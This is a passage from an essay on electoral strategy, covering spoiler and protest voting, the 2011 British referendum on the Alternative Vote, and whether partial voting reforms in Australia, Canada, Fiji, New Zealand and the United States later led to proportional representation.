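Losing is slightly better than compromising. But if the party is less than about 95% sure that the voter's ideal is −2, it should compromise, because she might learn that she likes right-wing policy and move to 2 permanently. Similarly, a right-wing party that wants 2 prefers a policy of 1 to 0.5 only if it is more than about 70% sure that the voter's ideal is 2. Otherwise it does better to win with 0.5 and leave her uncertain.

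Izzo proves in general that extreme preferences are not enough and that both parties need strong beliefs about what is best for the voter. The parties know that their beliefs conflict, but neither changes its own because the other disagrees. At least one of them must be badly overconfident. This counts against the strategy, though it may describe real political parties accurately.

Izzo's main example is Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for US president in 1964. He ran on a very conservative platform and lost to Lyndon Johnson in a landslide, and he later said he had never expected to win. Ronald Reagan, also a conservative, won the presidency sixteen years later. Goldwater's supporters may have been gambling that a loss would help their cause later, or they may just have wanted a candidate they agreed with. Primary voters face the same choice, since Izzo notes that choosing a platform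 in the model is equivalent to choosing a candidate who believes in it. A voter who wants the worse side to win so that the public will see how bad it is may not be 95% sure what the public will conclude.

### Punishing a party by leaving it

The philosophical paper *A Limited Defense of Spoiler Voting* argues that people with unusual political views should sometimes vote for a minor party to advance those views in the long run. Part of its case draws on the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's idea that politicians with a strong mandate may rely on their own judgement, while those with a weak one should defer more to their constituents. Guerrero measures a mandate by the winner's share of all eligible voters, so anyone can weaken it by voting for somebody else or staying at home.

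But staying at home doesn't show what the voter wants, and politicians will probably take her for one of the many people who don't care. Voting for the less bad main candidate shows support for policies she may dislike. A vote for a minor party weakens the winner's mandate and shows what she would prefer. If she dislikes public opinion even more than she dislikes the winner, though, she should want the winner to have a strong mandate and ignore public opinion.

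The paper then treats elections as a repeated game. A party needs two groups of voters, Radical and Moderate, to win, but it can adopt only one group's policies. Each cell shows the payoffs for Radical, Moderate and the party, in that order.

| | Party adopts Radical's policies | Party adopts Moderate's policies |
|---|---|---|
| **Both groups vote for the party** | 5, 0, 1 | −1, 5, 1 |
| **Either group deserts it** | −3, 1, 0 | −3, 1, 0 |

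Moderate can threaten to leave if the party adopts Radical's policies, because it would rather see the party lose (a payoff of 1) than win with them (0). Radical loses 2 by leaving a party that has adopted Moderate's policies, so the party expects it to stay. If Radical always stays, it gets −1 at every election.

Under John Nash's standard solution to bargaining problems, the party would adopt Radical's policies 7/30 of the time, or about 23%. Radical's average payoff would then be 0.4, which is 1.4 more than before. If one defeat is enough to force this deal, Radical recovers its loss of 2 within two elections.

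The case for deserting is weaker when punishment may fail. With a discount factor of 0.8 from one election to the next, the later gains are worth 5.6 today, so Radical should desert only if it thinks a single defeat has more than a 36% chance of producing the deal. If the party will give way only after two defeats in a row, the chance that those defeats produce the deal has to be above 80%. Moderate also has to keep to the deal at elections when the party adopts Radical's policies, even though Moderate would prefer the party to lose those elections. Radical has bargaining power only if it is large enough to make the party lose.

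Even in a large group, each member would rather let the others do the punishing. The paper discusses a computer simulation by the political scientist Robert Axelrod in which a player who cheated gained 3 points and everybody else lost 1. When a player punished a cheater, the cheater lost 9 points and the punisher lost 2. Cheating fell at first, but then players stopped punishing it, and it came back. Punishment lasted only when players could also punish those who had failed to punish cheaters. Radical voters can scold friends who vote for a main party, but because the ballot is secret, they can't be sure who did.

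### Is a lost moderate worse than a lost radical?

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, in *In defense of partisanship*, objects that a main party that loses radicals may look for votes elsewhere. Winning over a Republican voter gains the Democrats a vote and takes one from the Republicans, while winning over a Green only gains the Democrats a vote. Suppose that moving left would bring the Democrats 100,000 Greens but send 60,000 moderates to the Republicans. The Democrats would gain 40,000 votes overall, but the Republicans would gain 60,000, so the move would hurt the Democrats. The move helps them only if they gain more than two Greens for each moderate they lose to the Republicans.

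Sinhababu also points out that people who know a lot about elections sometimes fund small parties on the other side. In 2006 a Green Senate candidate in Pennsylvania received $66,000 in donations, all from Republican sources except for $30 from the candidate.

*A Limited Defense of Spoiler Voting* replies that moderates are hard to win over because both main parties are competing for them. A party may gain more from the same effort by courting a large group of radicals who would respond to a change of policy, provided that they are really willing to leave. This shows why the answer can vary from one election to another, but not that two Greens are usually easier to win than one moderate.

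Sinhababu would rather have dissatisfied voters use primaries, in which a party's supporters choose its candidate. If more than a third of the electorate supports a policy, its supporters can always take over one of the two parties, because its opponents are too few to outnumber them in both. The Tea Party, a conservative movement, changed the Republican Party in this way. But by Sinhababu's count, its candidates beat moderate Republicans in seven Senate primaries in 2010 and 2012 and then lost the general election, so this method can lose a party seats too. A voter who backs a radical in the primary still has to decide what to do in the general election if the radical loses.

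### Lesser-evil voting

*An Eight Point Brief for LEV (Lesser Evil Voting)* (Halle and Chomsky, 2016) recommends voting for a preferred third party, or not voting, in states where the result of the US presidential election is certain. In competitive states, Halle and Chomsky think left-wing voters should choose the less bad main candidate, who in 2016 was Hillary Clinton. They reject voting as self-expression because they think a vote's consequences for other people matter far more than "feeling good about ourselves".

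Halle and Chomsky also think that not voting for the lesser evil harms the left's own long-term aims. If Donald Trump won because left-wing voters had not supported Clinton, people would accuse the left of not caring about his victims. Many potential supporters would find the accusation convincing and stay loyal to the political establishment. Halle and Chomsky cite 1968, when they say part of the peace movement played down the danger of a Nixon presidency. They blame this for more deaths in Southeast Asia and a lasting split in the left.

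Halle and Chomsky had warned that a Trump victory would undermine the movement around Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator who had challenged Clinton for the nomination. Trump won in 2016, but Sanders came second again in the 2020 Democratic primaries, so the movement at least survived. It might have done better or worse if Clinton had won.

The two sides agree about most places. *A Limited Defense of Spoiler Voting* also argues that the case for a minor party is strongest where one vote can't affect who wins. In the example of Mary, the Green supporter in a close constituency, a Labour vote was worth 472 millionths of a point more to her than a Green one, counting only who would win the seat. Suppose 100,000 extra Green votes across the country would raise the chance of a policy she values at 50 points by ten percentage points. Each of those votes is then worth 50 millionths of a point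 as a message, so she should still vote Labour. In a safe seat where every tie was a hundred times less likely, the advantage of voting Labour would fall below 5 millionths, and she should vote Green.

### Nader in 2000

In 2000 Ralph Nader, the Green candidate, won 97,488 votes in Florida, about 180 times Bush's margin over Gore. Burden (2001), in *Did Ralph Nader Elect George W. Bush?*, reports what voters in a national exit poll said they would have done with only Bush and Gore on the ballot. Among Nader's voters, 47.7% said they would have chosen Gore, 21.9% Bush, and 30.5% would not have voted for president. If Florida's Nader voters were similar, Gore would have gained about 25,000 more votes than Bush did if Nader had not run.

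Burden concludes that Gore would almost certainly have won Florida, although a lead of that size would have been just small enough to require a recount. Bush probably lost little to Pat Buchanan, a former Republican. Buchanan won more votes than Gore's margin over Bush in Iowa, New Mexico, Oregon and Wisconsin, but his voters in the exit poll were slightly more likely to prefer Gore to Bush. Minor parties can hurt Republicans too. In the Niskanen Center's *When third parties matter*, Jonathan Cervas says that Trump would almost certainly have won Arizona and Georgia in 2020 if voters had ranked the candidates.

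In a national survey, only 9.4% of voters who rated Nader highest voted for him, while 52% chose Gore and 37.6% chose Bush. Only one in ten Nader voters later wished they could change their vote, although they knew how close the result had been.

It is hard to find anything that Nader's voters gained from their votes in 2000. Sinhababu notes that the Democrats had no left-wing resurgence, and that many Democratic senators voted for the Iraq War two years later. John Kerry, the party's next presidential candidate, was one of them. Nader ran again in 2004 and won less than half a percent of the national vote. The Democrats had therefore recovered most of those voters without moving far towards them, and in a repeated game this gives a party little reason to fear the next desertion. One case can't rule out some effect on later Democrats, but the immediate harm is much clearer than any later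 benefit.

### How often do such votes change the winner?

French elections let researchers estimate the harm done by voting for a sure loser across many races. If no candidate wins a majority in the first round, the top two advance to a second round a week later. In parliamentary and local elections, a third candidate can join them if she wins votes from more than 12.5% of registered citizens. Pons and Tricaud compared districts where the third candidate had just passed this threshold with districts where she had just missed it. Since these districts should otherwise be similar on average, differences in their second-round results show the effect of having her on the ballot.

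Her presence raised the share of registered citizens who voted for any candidate by 7.2 percentage points and lowered the top two candidates' combined share by 6.0 points. Many of her voters would therefore have abstained or cast a blank ballot without her. But Pons and Tricaud estimate that between 45.5% and 72.7% of her voters would otherwise have voted for one of the top two.

Most of the switchers would otherwise have voted for the leader politically closer to the third candidate. In an estimated 19.2% of races where the third candidate stood to the left or right of both leaders and had little chance of overtaking either, their switch gave victory to the candidate they liked least. The leader who lost as a result would have beaten each of the others in a two-way race, so the switchers' choice also went against what most voters wanted.

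Pons and Tricaud take this as evidence that many people vote expressively, because voters who cared only about the winner would have abandoned the third candidate. Their design can't separate expressive votes from votes meant to influence later elections, since the ballots are the same. But the first round had already shown exactly how many people supported the third candidate, so voting for her again a week later added little information. A voter trying to influence later elections would have needed another reason to do it, such as punishing the nearest main party. The comparison also doesn't show whether that party moved towards her voters at later elections.

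A protest vote, as Schimpf (2019) uses the term in *Anticipated Election Result and Protest Voting*, differs in that the voter temporarily deserts her favourite party to show that she is unhappy with it. A Labour supporter who votes Green for this reason is casting a protest vote, but a Green supporter who votes Green is not. Schimpf used a survey of people in three Canadian provinces, conducted before and after the 2015 federal election. The main analysis covers 1,139 respondents who had voted for their favourite party in 2011.

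After adjusting for other differences, people were 3.3 percentage points more likely to desert their favourite party if they thought another party, or no party, could best handle the issue that mattered most to them. A large gap between the voter's ideology and the party's raised the chance by 2.1 points. Several theories predict that people protest mainly when their party is sure to win or the local race isn't close, but Schimpf found no clear sign of this. Voters may therefore be taking risks that these theories predict they would avoid. However, the effects are small, and the survey did not ask whether people meant their votes as a protest.

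### Do parties move after losing votes?

Schimpf wrote in 2019 that researchers had not yet extensively and systematically tested whether parties react to protest votes. There is more evidence on small parties that threaten larger ones. *A Limited Defense of Spoiler Voting* describes Shigeo Hirano's (2008) work on how members of Congress voted before and during the rise of the Populists, an American farmers' and workers' party of the 1890s. The electoral threat from the Populists seemed to change those votes only in combination with the movement's efforts to organise and educate people.

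Ross Perot's 1992 campaign for US president, in which he won 19% of the vote, is the most encouraging case for a voter who backs a loser. In 1994 the Republicans campaigned on a "Contract with America" that included two of Perot's themes, fiscal responsibility and congressional term limits. Ronald Rapoport and Walter Stone found that two thirds of Perot's voters supported Republican candidates that year. Holian and colleagues (1997) also found that House members from districts where Perot had done well were more likely to vote against the North American Free Trade Agreement, which he opposed. Those members may have been responding to Perot's votes, or their constituents may have disliked the agreement and would have said so without him.

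Unlike Nader's platform, Perot's calls for term limits and a balanced budget did not lie at one end of the left-right spectrum, so the Republicans could adopt them without driving many moderates to the Democrats. Sinhababu's arithmetic is much less discouraging for a small party with demands like these. Perot also had many voters, and the Republicans had just lost the presidency.

Tarik Abou-Chadi and Werner Krause (2020) ran a stronger test in Europe, comparing elections where a radical right party narrowly passed the threshold for winning seats with elections where one narrowly missed it. Mainstream parties moved towards the radical right's positions when it entered parliament. This is good evidence that a small rival can change larger parties. But parties just above and just below the threshold had nearly the same share of the vote, so the difference must come from the seats or what went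 with them, such as publicity and money. A vote that helps a small party over the threshold may therefore achieve much more than one for a party that stays well below it.

Moving toward the voters it lost may not help the main party. May and Czymara, in *Mainstream parties adopting far-right rhetoric simply increases votes for far-right parties*, describe parties that tried to win back voters by adopting nationalist and anti-immigrant language and helped their rivals instead. A far-right voter who cares about policy might be happy with that outcome. But it gives the main party a reason to ignore the next group of voters who leave, especially if it suspects they would not come back.

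## Should supporters of proportional representation have voted for the Alternative Vote in 2011?

On 5 May 2011, British voters decided whether to replace FPTP with AV for elections to the House of Commons. Supporters of PR campaigned on both sides. They disagreed about how much AV was worth in itself (*v* in the rule for accepting or holding out), and about the chances of getting PR if AV won (*q*1) and if it lost (*q*0).

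### How AV came to be on the ballot

No party won a majority in the May 2010 general election. The Conservatives had promised to keep FPTP, and the Liberal Democrats wanted the single transferable vote. Only Labour, which lost, had promised a referendum on AV. In the coalition talks the Liberal Democrats asked for PR, and the Conservatives made a referendum on AV part of their final offer. According to *Was there a referendum on proportional representation?* (Livingston, 2021), the negotiators thought AV had a good chance of winning because Labour had already endorsed it.

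Labour may have offered the Liberal Democrats more, but accounts differ. *Le référendum britannique sur le système de vote alternatif*, a paper delivered at the House of Lords that September, mentions an unconfirmed story that Gordon Brown, the outgoing prime minister, proposed to introduce AV without a referendum. According to Owen (2011), *I support a PR system, but I will be voting 'no'*, Labour offered a referendum with a choice between FPTP, AV and PR. The Green MP Caroline Lucas later tried to add more voting systems to the ballot, but Parliament rejected her amendment.

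Whiteley, Clarke and colleagues (2011), in *Britain Says NO*, call the coalition's deal "a compromise which neither party really wanted". Both parties agreed to vote for the referendum in Parliament and then to campaign on opposite sides. Opponents sometimes offer a small reform because they expect it to prevent a larger one, but the Conservatives made their offer because they needed a coalition partner, and they meant to defeat AV. Their offer is therefore weak evidence about whether AV would have helped or hindered proportional representation.

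AV had few enthusiasts even among the people who campaigned for it. Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat leader, had called it a "miserable little compromise" before the 2010 election. Sir Austen Chamberlain described the same problem when the Commons debated AV in 1931, saying that the proposal was "intensely disliked by its friends".

### The case for Yes

The Electoral Reform Society and most Liberal Democrats supported AV. The society's *AV* called the reform "a logical next step" in a history that included the secret ballot and votes for women. In the same publication, one of the society's analysts went further and described "a truly historic leap" (White, 2010).

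Some of their arguments had nothing to do with PR. Under AV, a voter could rank a small party first without wasting her vote, and most MPs would need support from beyond their own party's voters. IPPR's *The Right Alternative?* preferred AV to FPTP because it was better at reflecting a diverse electorate, but acknowledged that AV would not give every party a fair share of seats. These are reasons to give AV a positive *v*.

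Others argued that AV could be a stepping stone to PR. Eaton (2011), in *If you want PR, vote Yes tomorrow*, argued that if Britain could change its voting system once, it could do so again. Andrew Jones, a student Liberal Democrat writing for Lib Dem Voice, pointed to Wales, where voters narrowly approved a devolved assembly in 1997 and gave it law-making powers in 2011 with 63.5% in favour. Jones contrasted this with Scotland, where devolution stalled for nearly twenty years after the failed referendum of 1979, and Australia, which had not voted again on becoming a republic since rejecting the idea in 1999.

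The Welsh example is weaker than it looks, because the 1997 vote created an assembly whose members had an interest in getting more powers, whereas MPs elected under AV would have had an interest in keeping AV. AV might still have strengthened the Liberal Democrats, who wanted PR. In a comment on Rennard's *Why David Owen is wrong on the AV referendum*, a campaigner for "No to AV, Yes to PR" agreed that the party stood to gain more from AV than any other.

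### The case for No

David Owen, a former leader of the Social Democratic Party, had campaigned for PR for more than two decades and became the best-known supporter of "No to AV, Yes to PR". He thought AV would "replace a bad system with a worse one". He argued that it would keep safe seats and tactical voting, and could make results even less proportional.

The claim about proportionality was reasonable. Livingston, writing for the Electoral Reform Society ten years after it had campaigned for AV, calls AV "a watered down version of First Past the Post". An official commission estimated that AV would have enlarged Labour's landslide majority in 1997, and the society's own research suggested it would have increased the Conservatives' majority in 2015 from 12 to 24.

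Owen also thought AV would end reform, because people would not demand further change if they liked it and would go back to FPTP if they didn't. Four other PR supporters made the same argument in a letter to the Independent, which Anderson (2011) reprinted in *Why We Should Vote Down AV*. They expected AV to last for decades, as it had in Australia, or to give way to FPTP, as it had in two Canadian provinces. But the argument leaves out the possibility that voters would like ranking candidates, dislike the resulting shares of seats, and ask for the single transferable vote.

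Owen urged people to vote out of belief and "not for a tactical or questionable long-term advantage". He preferred FPTP to AV, so a No vote was sincere for him by the definitions used here. A PR supporter who thought AV slightly better than FPTP but voted No to preserve the chance of PR was doing what Owen advised against.

He hoped that a principled No vote from reformers would show that they still wanted PR. But they could not say so on the ballot paper, so they had to explain themselves elsewhere, such as in newspaper articles and opinion polls.

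Members of the campaign group 38 Degrees gave similar reasons. One member who was voting Yes said of AV, "It isn't the whole journey, but it is a first step". Another, Cathy, who was voting No, said, "Either go whole hog proportional, or keep it as it is".

### What each side predicted

Both sides made predictions specific enough to check later, although each could only be tested if the referendum went the right way.

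| | If AV wins | If AV loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Eaton (Yes)** | PR becomes more likely. | There is almost no chance of a referendum on PR. Opponents say that people who refused a moderate change won't accept a radical one. |
| **Jones (Yes)** | Campaigners keep going, and PR is possible within a few years. | PR may take half a lifetime, and the Liberal Democrats may lose support. |
| **Owen (No)** | Either AV satisfies people or Britain returns to FPTP. | No referendum on PR follows immediately, but demand for it survives and voters keep leaving the main parties. |
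| **A "No to AV, Yes to PR" campaigner** | Labour and the Conservatives say for decades that they have already reformed the system. | Reformers concentrate on local elections and the House of Lords, and the prime minister, David Cameron, may offer more. |

The campaigner's predictions come from the comments under Jones's article. A reader of Anderson's blog was more pessimistic than any of them. That reader expected to hear after a No vote that the people had spoken against PR, and after a Yes vote that Britain now had PR and needed no further change.

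### The result, and why people voted as they did

AV lost by 13,013,123 votes to 6,152,607, or 67.9% to 32.1%, on a turnout of 42%. A year earlier, polls had put Yes ahead by 59% to 32%. Seawright (2013) argues in *'Yes, the census'* that reform through such a referendum was "doomed from the outset", partly because voters in referendums tend to favour the status quo. That is easier to say in hindsight, but it suggests that the early polls were a poor guide.

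Whiteley and colleagues surveyed more than 22,000 people online before the vote and questioned most of them again afterwards. People's views on the merits of AV and FPTP predicted their votes far better than anything else. With everything else held at its average, going from the least to the most favourable view of AV raised the chance of a Yes vote by 99 percentage points. This finding is less informative than it sounds, because saying that AV is fairer and more accurate is almost the same as saying you will vote for it. Some people may also have decided how to vote first and found their reasons later.

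Feelings about party leaders also mattered. Moving from the strongest dislike of Clegg to the strongest liking raised the chance of a Yes vote by 32 percentage points, while the same change for Cameron lowered it by 32. Clegg's average rating had fallen from 5.6 out of 10 to 3.7 in a year, and the No campaign put his broken tuition-fee promise on its main leaflet. The campaign also claimed that AV would cost £250 million. *Le référendum britannique* says the campaigners later admitted that they had more or less invented this figure.

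In one poll taken just over a week before the referendum, 51% of people said they understood AV only partly or not at all. People who knew more about politics were more likely to vote Yes, but even in the best-informed group only 48% did.

It is unclear how PR supporters split, because Whiteley and colleagues report votes by party, not by whether people wanted PR. Among Liberal Democrat identifiers who voted, 80% chose Yes, so at most one in five followed Owen, and some of those who voted No may simply have preferred FPTP. Liberal Democrat votes are a poor substitute for a direct measure, since many PR supporters identified with other parties. Among Labour identifiers, 54% voted Yes, while 88% of Conservatives voted No.

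About 3.4 million people, more than a quarter of all No voters, would have had to switch sides to reverse the result. It seems unlikely that so many of them were reformers holding out for PR. Owen's campaign may have taken some votes from AV, but it probably didn't change the outcome.

Did voters reject AV in particular or reform in general? In a poll for the Electoral Reform Society a year after the referendum, 52% of respondents agreed that Britain should use a system in which parties' seats more closely matched their votes, and 21% disagreed. Ghose (2012), in *Asking a different question on the anniversary of AV*, takes this as evidence that the No vote did not show confidence in FPTP. But the poll question mentioned no disadvantages of PR. Whiteley and colleagues tested seven statements about voting systems, and the only one to win majority agreement (56%) was that FPTP lets voters hold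 parties responsible. Since PR usually leads to coalitions, that belief counts against PR at least as much as against AV.

### Which beliefs favoured which vote?

None of these campaigners gave probabilities, so the numbers below are only illustrations. Here *q*1 and *q*0 are the chances that Britain will use PR to elect the Commons by 2041, thirty years after the referendum.

| Beliefs in 2011 | *v* | *q*1 | *q*0 | Value if AV wins | Value if AV loses | Vote |
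|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV is slightly better than FPTP and leads to PR | 0.1 | 30% | 10% | 0.37 | 0.10 | Yes |
| AV is slightly better, and PR is unlikely either way | 0.1 | 5% | 5% | 0.145 | 0.05 | Yes |
| AV is slightly better but blocks PR | 0.1 | 5% | 25% | 0.145 | 0.25 | No |
| AV is much better but blocks PR | 0.3 | 5% | 25% | 0.335 | 0.25 | Yes |
| AV is slightly worse but leads to PR | −0.1 | 30% | 10% | 0.23 | 0.10 | Yes |
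| AV is slightly worse, and PR is unlikely either way | −0.1 | 5% | 5% | −0.045 | 0.05 | No |

Anyone who agreed with the gloomy reader of Anderson's blog should have ignored PR and voted on the merits of AV. Owen's vote against AV also made sense given his assumptions that AV is worse than FPTP and wouldn't lead to PR.

A No vote was harder to justify for a PR supporter who thought AV a small improvement. With *v* at 0.1 and *q*1 at 5%, it made sense only if rejecting AV raised the chance of PR by more than 9.5 percentage points. Owen gave reasons to think that *q*1 was low, but few to think that *q*0 was much higher. He admitted that a defeat for AV would not immediately bring a referendum on PR, and Rennard, a Liberal Democrat peer, complained that Owen had no alternative strategy for getting one. The campaigner who hoped for local reform and a better offer from Cameron did describe a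 way to reach PR. But Cameron opposed all electoral reform, and a heavy defeat for AV would give him less reason to offer any.

The wait for PR also gave this voter a reason to vote Yes. Britain has held four general elections since the referendum, and if AV was an improvement, she would have benefited from it at each one while she waited.

By the eve of the vote, these calculations mattered less than they had a few months before. Eaton reported a final poll with No 36 points ahead, which was almost exactly the actual margin. A PR supporter who believed the poll had only the size of the defeat left to consider. Whiteley and colleagues think a closer vote might have allowed reformers to raise PR in later coalition talks, so even reformers who wanted AV to lose had some reason to vote Yes.

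### PR in Britain since 2011

Whiteley and colleagues predicted that the question was unlikely to be reopened "for many years" because opponents could say that the people had spoken. Opponents did use this argument, and Livingston wrote in 2021 that whenever PR came up online, somebody would claim that Britain had already held a referendum on it. Martin and Symonds still mentioned the result in 2026, introducing the new plans for reform as coming "15 years after voters said no".

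Demand for PR survived, as Owen had predicted. Wilks-Heeg (2011) made the same prediction on polling day in *Whatever the result, the AV referendum won't end the struggle*. By late 2024, 60% of the public supported changing the voting system, according to British Social Attitudes figures cited by Left Foot Forward. Voters also kept leaving the two main parties. Labour and the Conservatives together won only 57.4% of the vote in 2024, while Reform UK won 14.3% of the vote and 0.8% of the seats, according to a guide from Open Britain.

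Jones was right that the Liberal Democrats would suffer, at least for a while. They fell from 57 seats to 8 in 2015, though tuition fees and the coalition itself probably did more damage than AV. They recovered to 72 in 2024. The hoped-for progress on reform elsewhere has mostly not happened. Wales now elects its parliament entirely from party lists, but English councils still use FPTP and the House of Lords remains unelected.

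Labour changed its position slowly. In 2022 its conference voted for PR, but HuffPost UK's *Keir Starmer On Collision Course With Party Members* reported that Starmer, then the party's leader, called the change "not a priority". Andy Burnham, as Labour's election coordinator in 2011, said the party would concentrate on the local, Scottish and Welsh elections held on the day of the referendum instead of campaigning for AV. But in September 2026, as prime minister, he told the party's conference that he agreed with its votes for electoral reform and announced the national commission (Barber, 2026, *Campaigners hail ‘historic moment’ as Andy Burnham announces national commission*). Almost 200 MPs had already signed an amendment calling for a commission.

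Burnham has also promised to put reform in Labour's next manifesto (Mortimer, 2026, *Andy Burnham's Pledge for Electoral Reform*). He does not intend to change the system before the election. When a Liberal Democrat MP asked him to, he replied that "there needs to be a mandate to make that change" (Kieran, 2026, *Could This Be Burnham’s Biggest Own Goal?*).

The other parties' positions mostly follow their interests. In 2024 the Liberal Democrats, the Scottish National Party and Plaid Cymru all proposed the single transferable vote, and the Greens wanted a proportional system but did not name one (Ford, 2026, *Has the Moment for Electoral Reform at Westminster Finally Arrived?*). The Conservatives still support FPTP. Support for change among Reform UK's politicians and voters has declined since the party took the lead in the polls.

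Ford thinks the Commons probably has a majority for change in principle, but that agreeing on a particular system could be harder. Labour may also lose its majority before it can legislate. Bale (2026), in *Burnham’s proposed electoral reform could have unpredictable effects*, warns that electoral reform usually comes out of compromises between politicians pursuing their own interests, which is how AV reached the ballot in 2011. This could happen again, since the APPG for Fair Elections has proposed that the commission consider whether another system would serve Britain better than FPTP, and a commission with that remit could recommend AV.

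### What nobody can know about a Yes

AV never came into force, so predictions about what would follow a Yes vote were never tested. Fifteen years without PR show that Eaton and Rennard were right about the short-term harm of losing. But winning might not have been any better, because Owen may have been right that people would be satisfied with AV or return to FPTP.

The *q*0 that mattered to an individual voter was the chance of PR if AV lost by a single vote. AV lost by almost seven million votes, so the years since 2011 are also weak evidence about that chance.

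Owen's supporters could argue that holding out is finally working, since FPTP produced the disproportionate result of 2024, which helped to revive the case for PR. But AV can produce results just as disproportionate, as Australia's latest election shows, so it might have created the same pressure. AV would also have changed who won some seats from 2015 onwards, and perhaps who governed and when Britain held later elections. Even if Burnham's plan does lead to PR, people who voted No in 2011 to hold out for PR won't know whether a Yes result would have brought it sooner.

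## Have partial electoral reforms elsewhere led on to fuller ones?

Britain rejected AV, but other countries adopted it or a similar system, and some of them later adopted PR for at least part of their parliament. It is harder to find one that adopted PR because of AV.

### Australia

Australia introduced AV for its House of Representatives in 1918, weeks after Labor won a by-election with about a third of the vote because its opponents split the remaining vote. AV allowed farmers' candidates and the governing Nationalists to stand in the same district without giving the seat to Labor. The House still uses AV.

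From 1919, voters ranked candidates for the Senate too, but the counting method let one majority win every vacant seat in a state. After the 1946 election, Labor held 33 of the 36 seats. In 1948, the Labor government replaced this method with the single transferable vote (STV), the form of PR that Northern Ireland uses. Labor had a selfish reason, since PR would protect its position in the Senate if voters turned against the party. It lost the House in 1949 but kept its Senate majority.

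By then Australians had been ranking candidates for thirty years, so STV didn't need an unfamiliar ballot paper. This may have helped a little, but if it were enough, the House would presumably have changed as well. Likewise, the four mainland states with an upper house later adopted PR for it, but all five mainland states still use AV for the lower house, which chooses the government. New South Wales used STV for its lower house in the early 1920s, then gave it up for single-member districts.

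In Australia's House of Representatives, the alternative vote (AV) mainly helped the two non-Labor parties, now the Liberals and the Nationals, to win seats. These parties have governed together for much of the time since, so AV became a new status quo that the people in power had little reason to replace.

### Canadian provinces and Fiji

In British Columbia, AV brought a new party to power, which then abolished it. The Liberals and Conservatives, who had governed the province together, introduced AV before the 1952 election to keep out the socialist Co-operative Commonwealth Federation (CCF). Each expected its supporters to rank the other's candidates second. Many instead ranked Social Credit second, a party that had won no seats at the previous election. Social Credit took 19 of the 48 seats, one more than the CCF, although the CCF had more first preferences. It won a majority in 1953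 and then restored FPTP.

Alberta and Manitoba are stronger evidence against the stepping-stone theory, because their experiments lasted for decades. From the 1920s to the 1950s both provinces used STV in their largest cities and AV in the countryside. PR came first in Manitoba, where Winnipeg had STV seven years before rural areas had AV. Rural voters in the two provinces ranked candidates for about thirty years while nearby cities used PR, but neither province extended PR to them, and in the mid-1950s both went back to FPTP everywhere. AV had not changed who governed or, apparently, what people wanted. The two cases don't support holding out for PR either, since the cities lost it at the same time.

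Fiji is the one country here where PR replaced AV in the chamber that chooses the government. Its 1997 constitution introduced AV in the hope that indigenous Fijian and Indo-Fijian politicians would moderate their positions to win each other's second preferences. In 1999 the Labour Party won 37 of 71 seats with about a third of first preferences, and its leader became the first Indo-Fijian prime minister. A coup removed him a year later. After another coup in 2006, the military government wrote a new constitution with party-list PR, which Fiji first used in 2014. AV had changed who governed, and its lopsided results may have made it easier to discard. But the switch to PR depended on a coup, so Fiji gives reformers little reason to raise their estimate of *q*1, the chance that accepting a partial reform leads to the full one.

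### New Zealand

New Zealand also tried a partial reform. In 1908 and 1911 it held runoffs in districts where nobody won a majority, but it abolished them in 1913. Eighty years later it switched directly from FPTP to PR.

In New Zealand, the National Party won a majority of seats in 1978 and 1981 with fewer votes than Labour. A Labour government then appointed a Royal Commission, which considered the alternative vote, the single transferable vote and two systems that combine local members with members from party lists. Under the mixed-member proportional system (MMP), list seats offset disproportionate district results, so each party's total is close to its share of the vote. Under the less proportional supplementary-member system, parties receive only the list seats in proportion to their votes, so a party that sweeps the districts keeps most of its advantage. The Commission recommended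 MMP in 1986.

Leading politicians in both main parties disliked the idea, but both parties had promised a referendum. A non-binding vote in September 1992 asked people whether they wanted to change the system and, separately, which alternative they preferred. Turnout was 55%, and 84.7% voted for change.

| Alternative to FPTP | Share of votes, 1992 |
|---|---|
| MMP | 70.5% |
| STV | 17.4% |
| AV | 6.6% |
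| Supplementary member | 5.6% |

In November 1993 MMP beat FPTP by 53.9% to 46.1% in a binding vote.

This agenda let PR supporters compare AV with PR directly. They did not have to guess, as British supporters did in 2011, whether rejecting a weak reform would bring a stronger one. If the government had offered only AV in 1992, many of the same people might have voted for it, and commentators would have learned little about how many wanted PR.

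Richie Terrell and Richie, in *Winning proportional representation*, credit New Zealand's Royal Commission with giving reformers one viable proposal to unite behind. The first referendum then showed politicians how much support it had. Both steps made the final vote harder to avoid, though neither changed the voting system or who held power. New Zealanders kept MMP by 57.8% to 42.2% in 2011, the year Britain rejected AV.

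### British Columbia's near miss and Canada's federal promise

Half a century after it abandoned AV, British Columbia asked a citizens' assembly of randomly chosen residents to recommend a voting system, and the assembly chose STV. The government required 60% support in a referendum and a majority in at least 60% of the districts.

| Year | Support for PR | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 57.7% for STV | Below the required 60% |
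| 2009 | 39.1% for STV | Defeated |
| 2018 | 38.7% for PR, with three versions on offer | Defeated |

What followed the 2005 vote is relevant to *q*0, which for an individual voter is the chance of full reform after a *narrow* defeat, although that vote wasn't on a partial reform. The narrow defeat left the existing system in place. It led to another referendum within four years, but by then support had fallen by more than 18 percentage points and was no longer a majority.

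Justin Trudeau promised that Canada's 2015 federal election would be the last under FPTP. His Liberals then won 184 of 338 seats with 39.5% of the vote. Trudeau preferred a ranked ballot in single-member districts (AV). The New Democrats and Greens wanted PR and suspected that AV would help the Liberals, whom many voters to their left and right would rank second. The Conservatives insisted on a referendum. In December 2016 a parliamentary committee recommended a referendum on a proportional system, and in February 2017 the government dropped the promise, saying there was no consensus.

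The disagreement between supporters of AV and PR was real and gave Trudeau a reason to stop, but it may not have been his only one. His party had just won a majority under the system he had promised to replace. The Liberals had enough seats to pass AV alone, but every other party would probably have accused them of rigging the next election. Since no reform passed, we can't tell from this episode what AV would have led to. But it shows that a government can promise reform without saying which kind, and that its supporters may find out only after the election that they wanted a different one.

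### Ranked-choice voting as a first step in the United States

Americans call AV ranked-choice voting (RCV) and often call STV its "proportional form". These names suggest that AV leads to STV, and the campaign group FairVote, which began in 1992 as Citizens for Proportional Representation, has built its strategy on this idea. FairVote's *The Fair Representation Act* describes the reform it now wants for Congress, with ranked ballots and districts that elect several members of the House.

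Rob Richie, who led FairVote for 31 years, and Cynthia Richie Terrell, who served on its board, argue that RCV is the most likely path to national change. They think it is the best way to fill single-seat offices such as mayor and governor. STV would let people use the same sort of ballot for legislatures. Unlike a party-list system, it also works in the many city elections where parties don't appear on the ballot. Richie Terrell and Richie counted 27 consecutive ballot victories for RCV by late 2023, seven of which included the proportional form.

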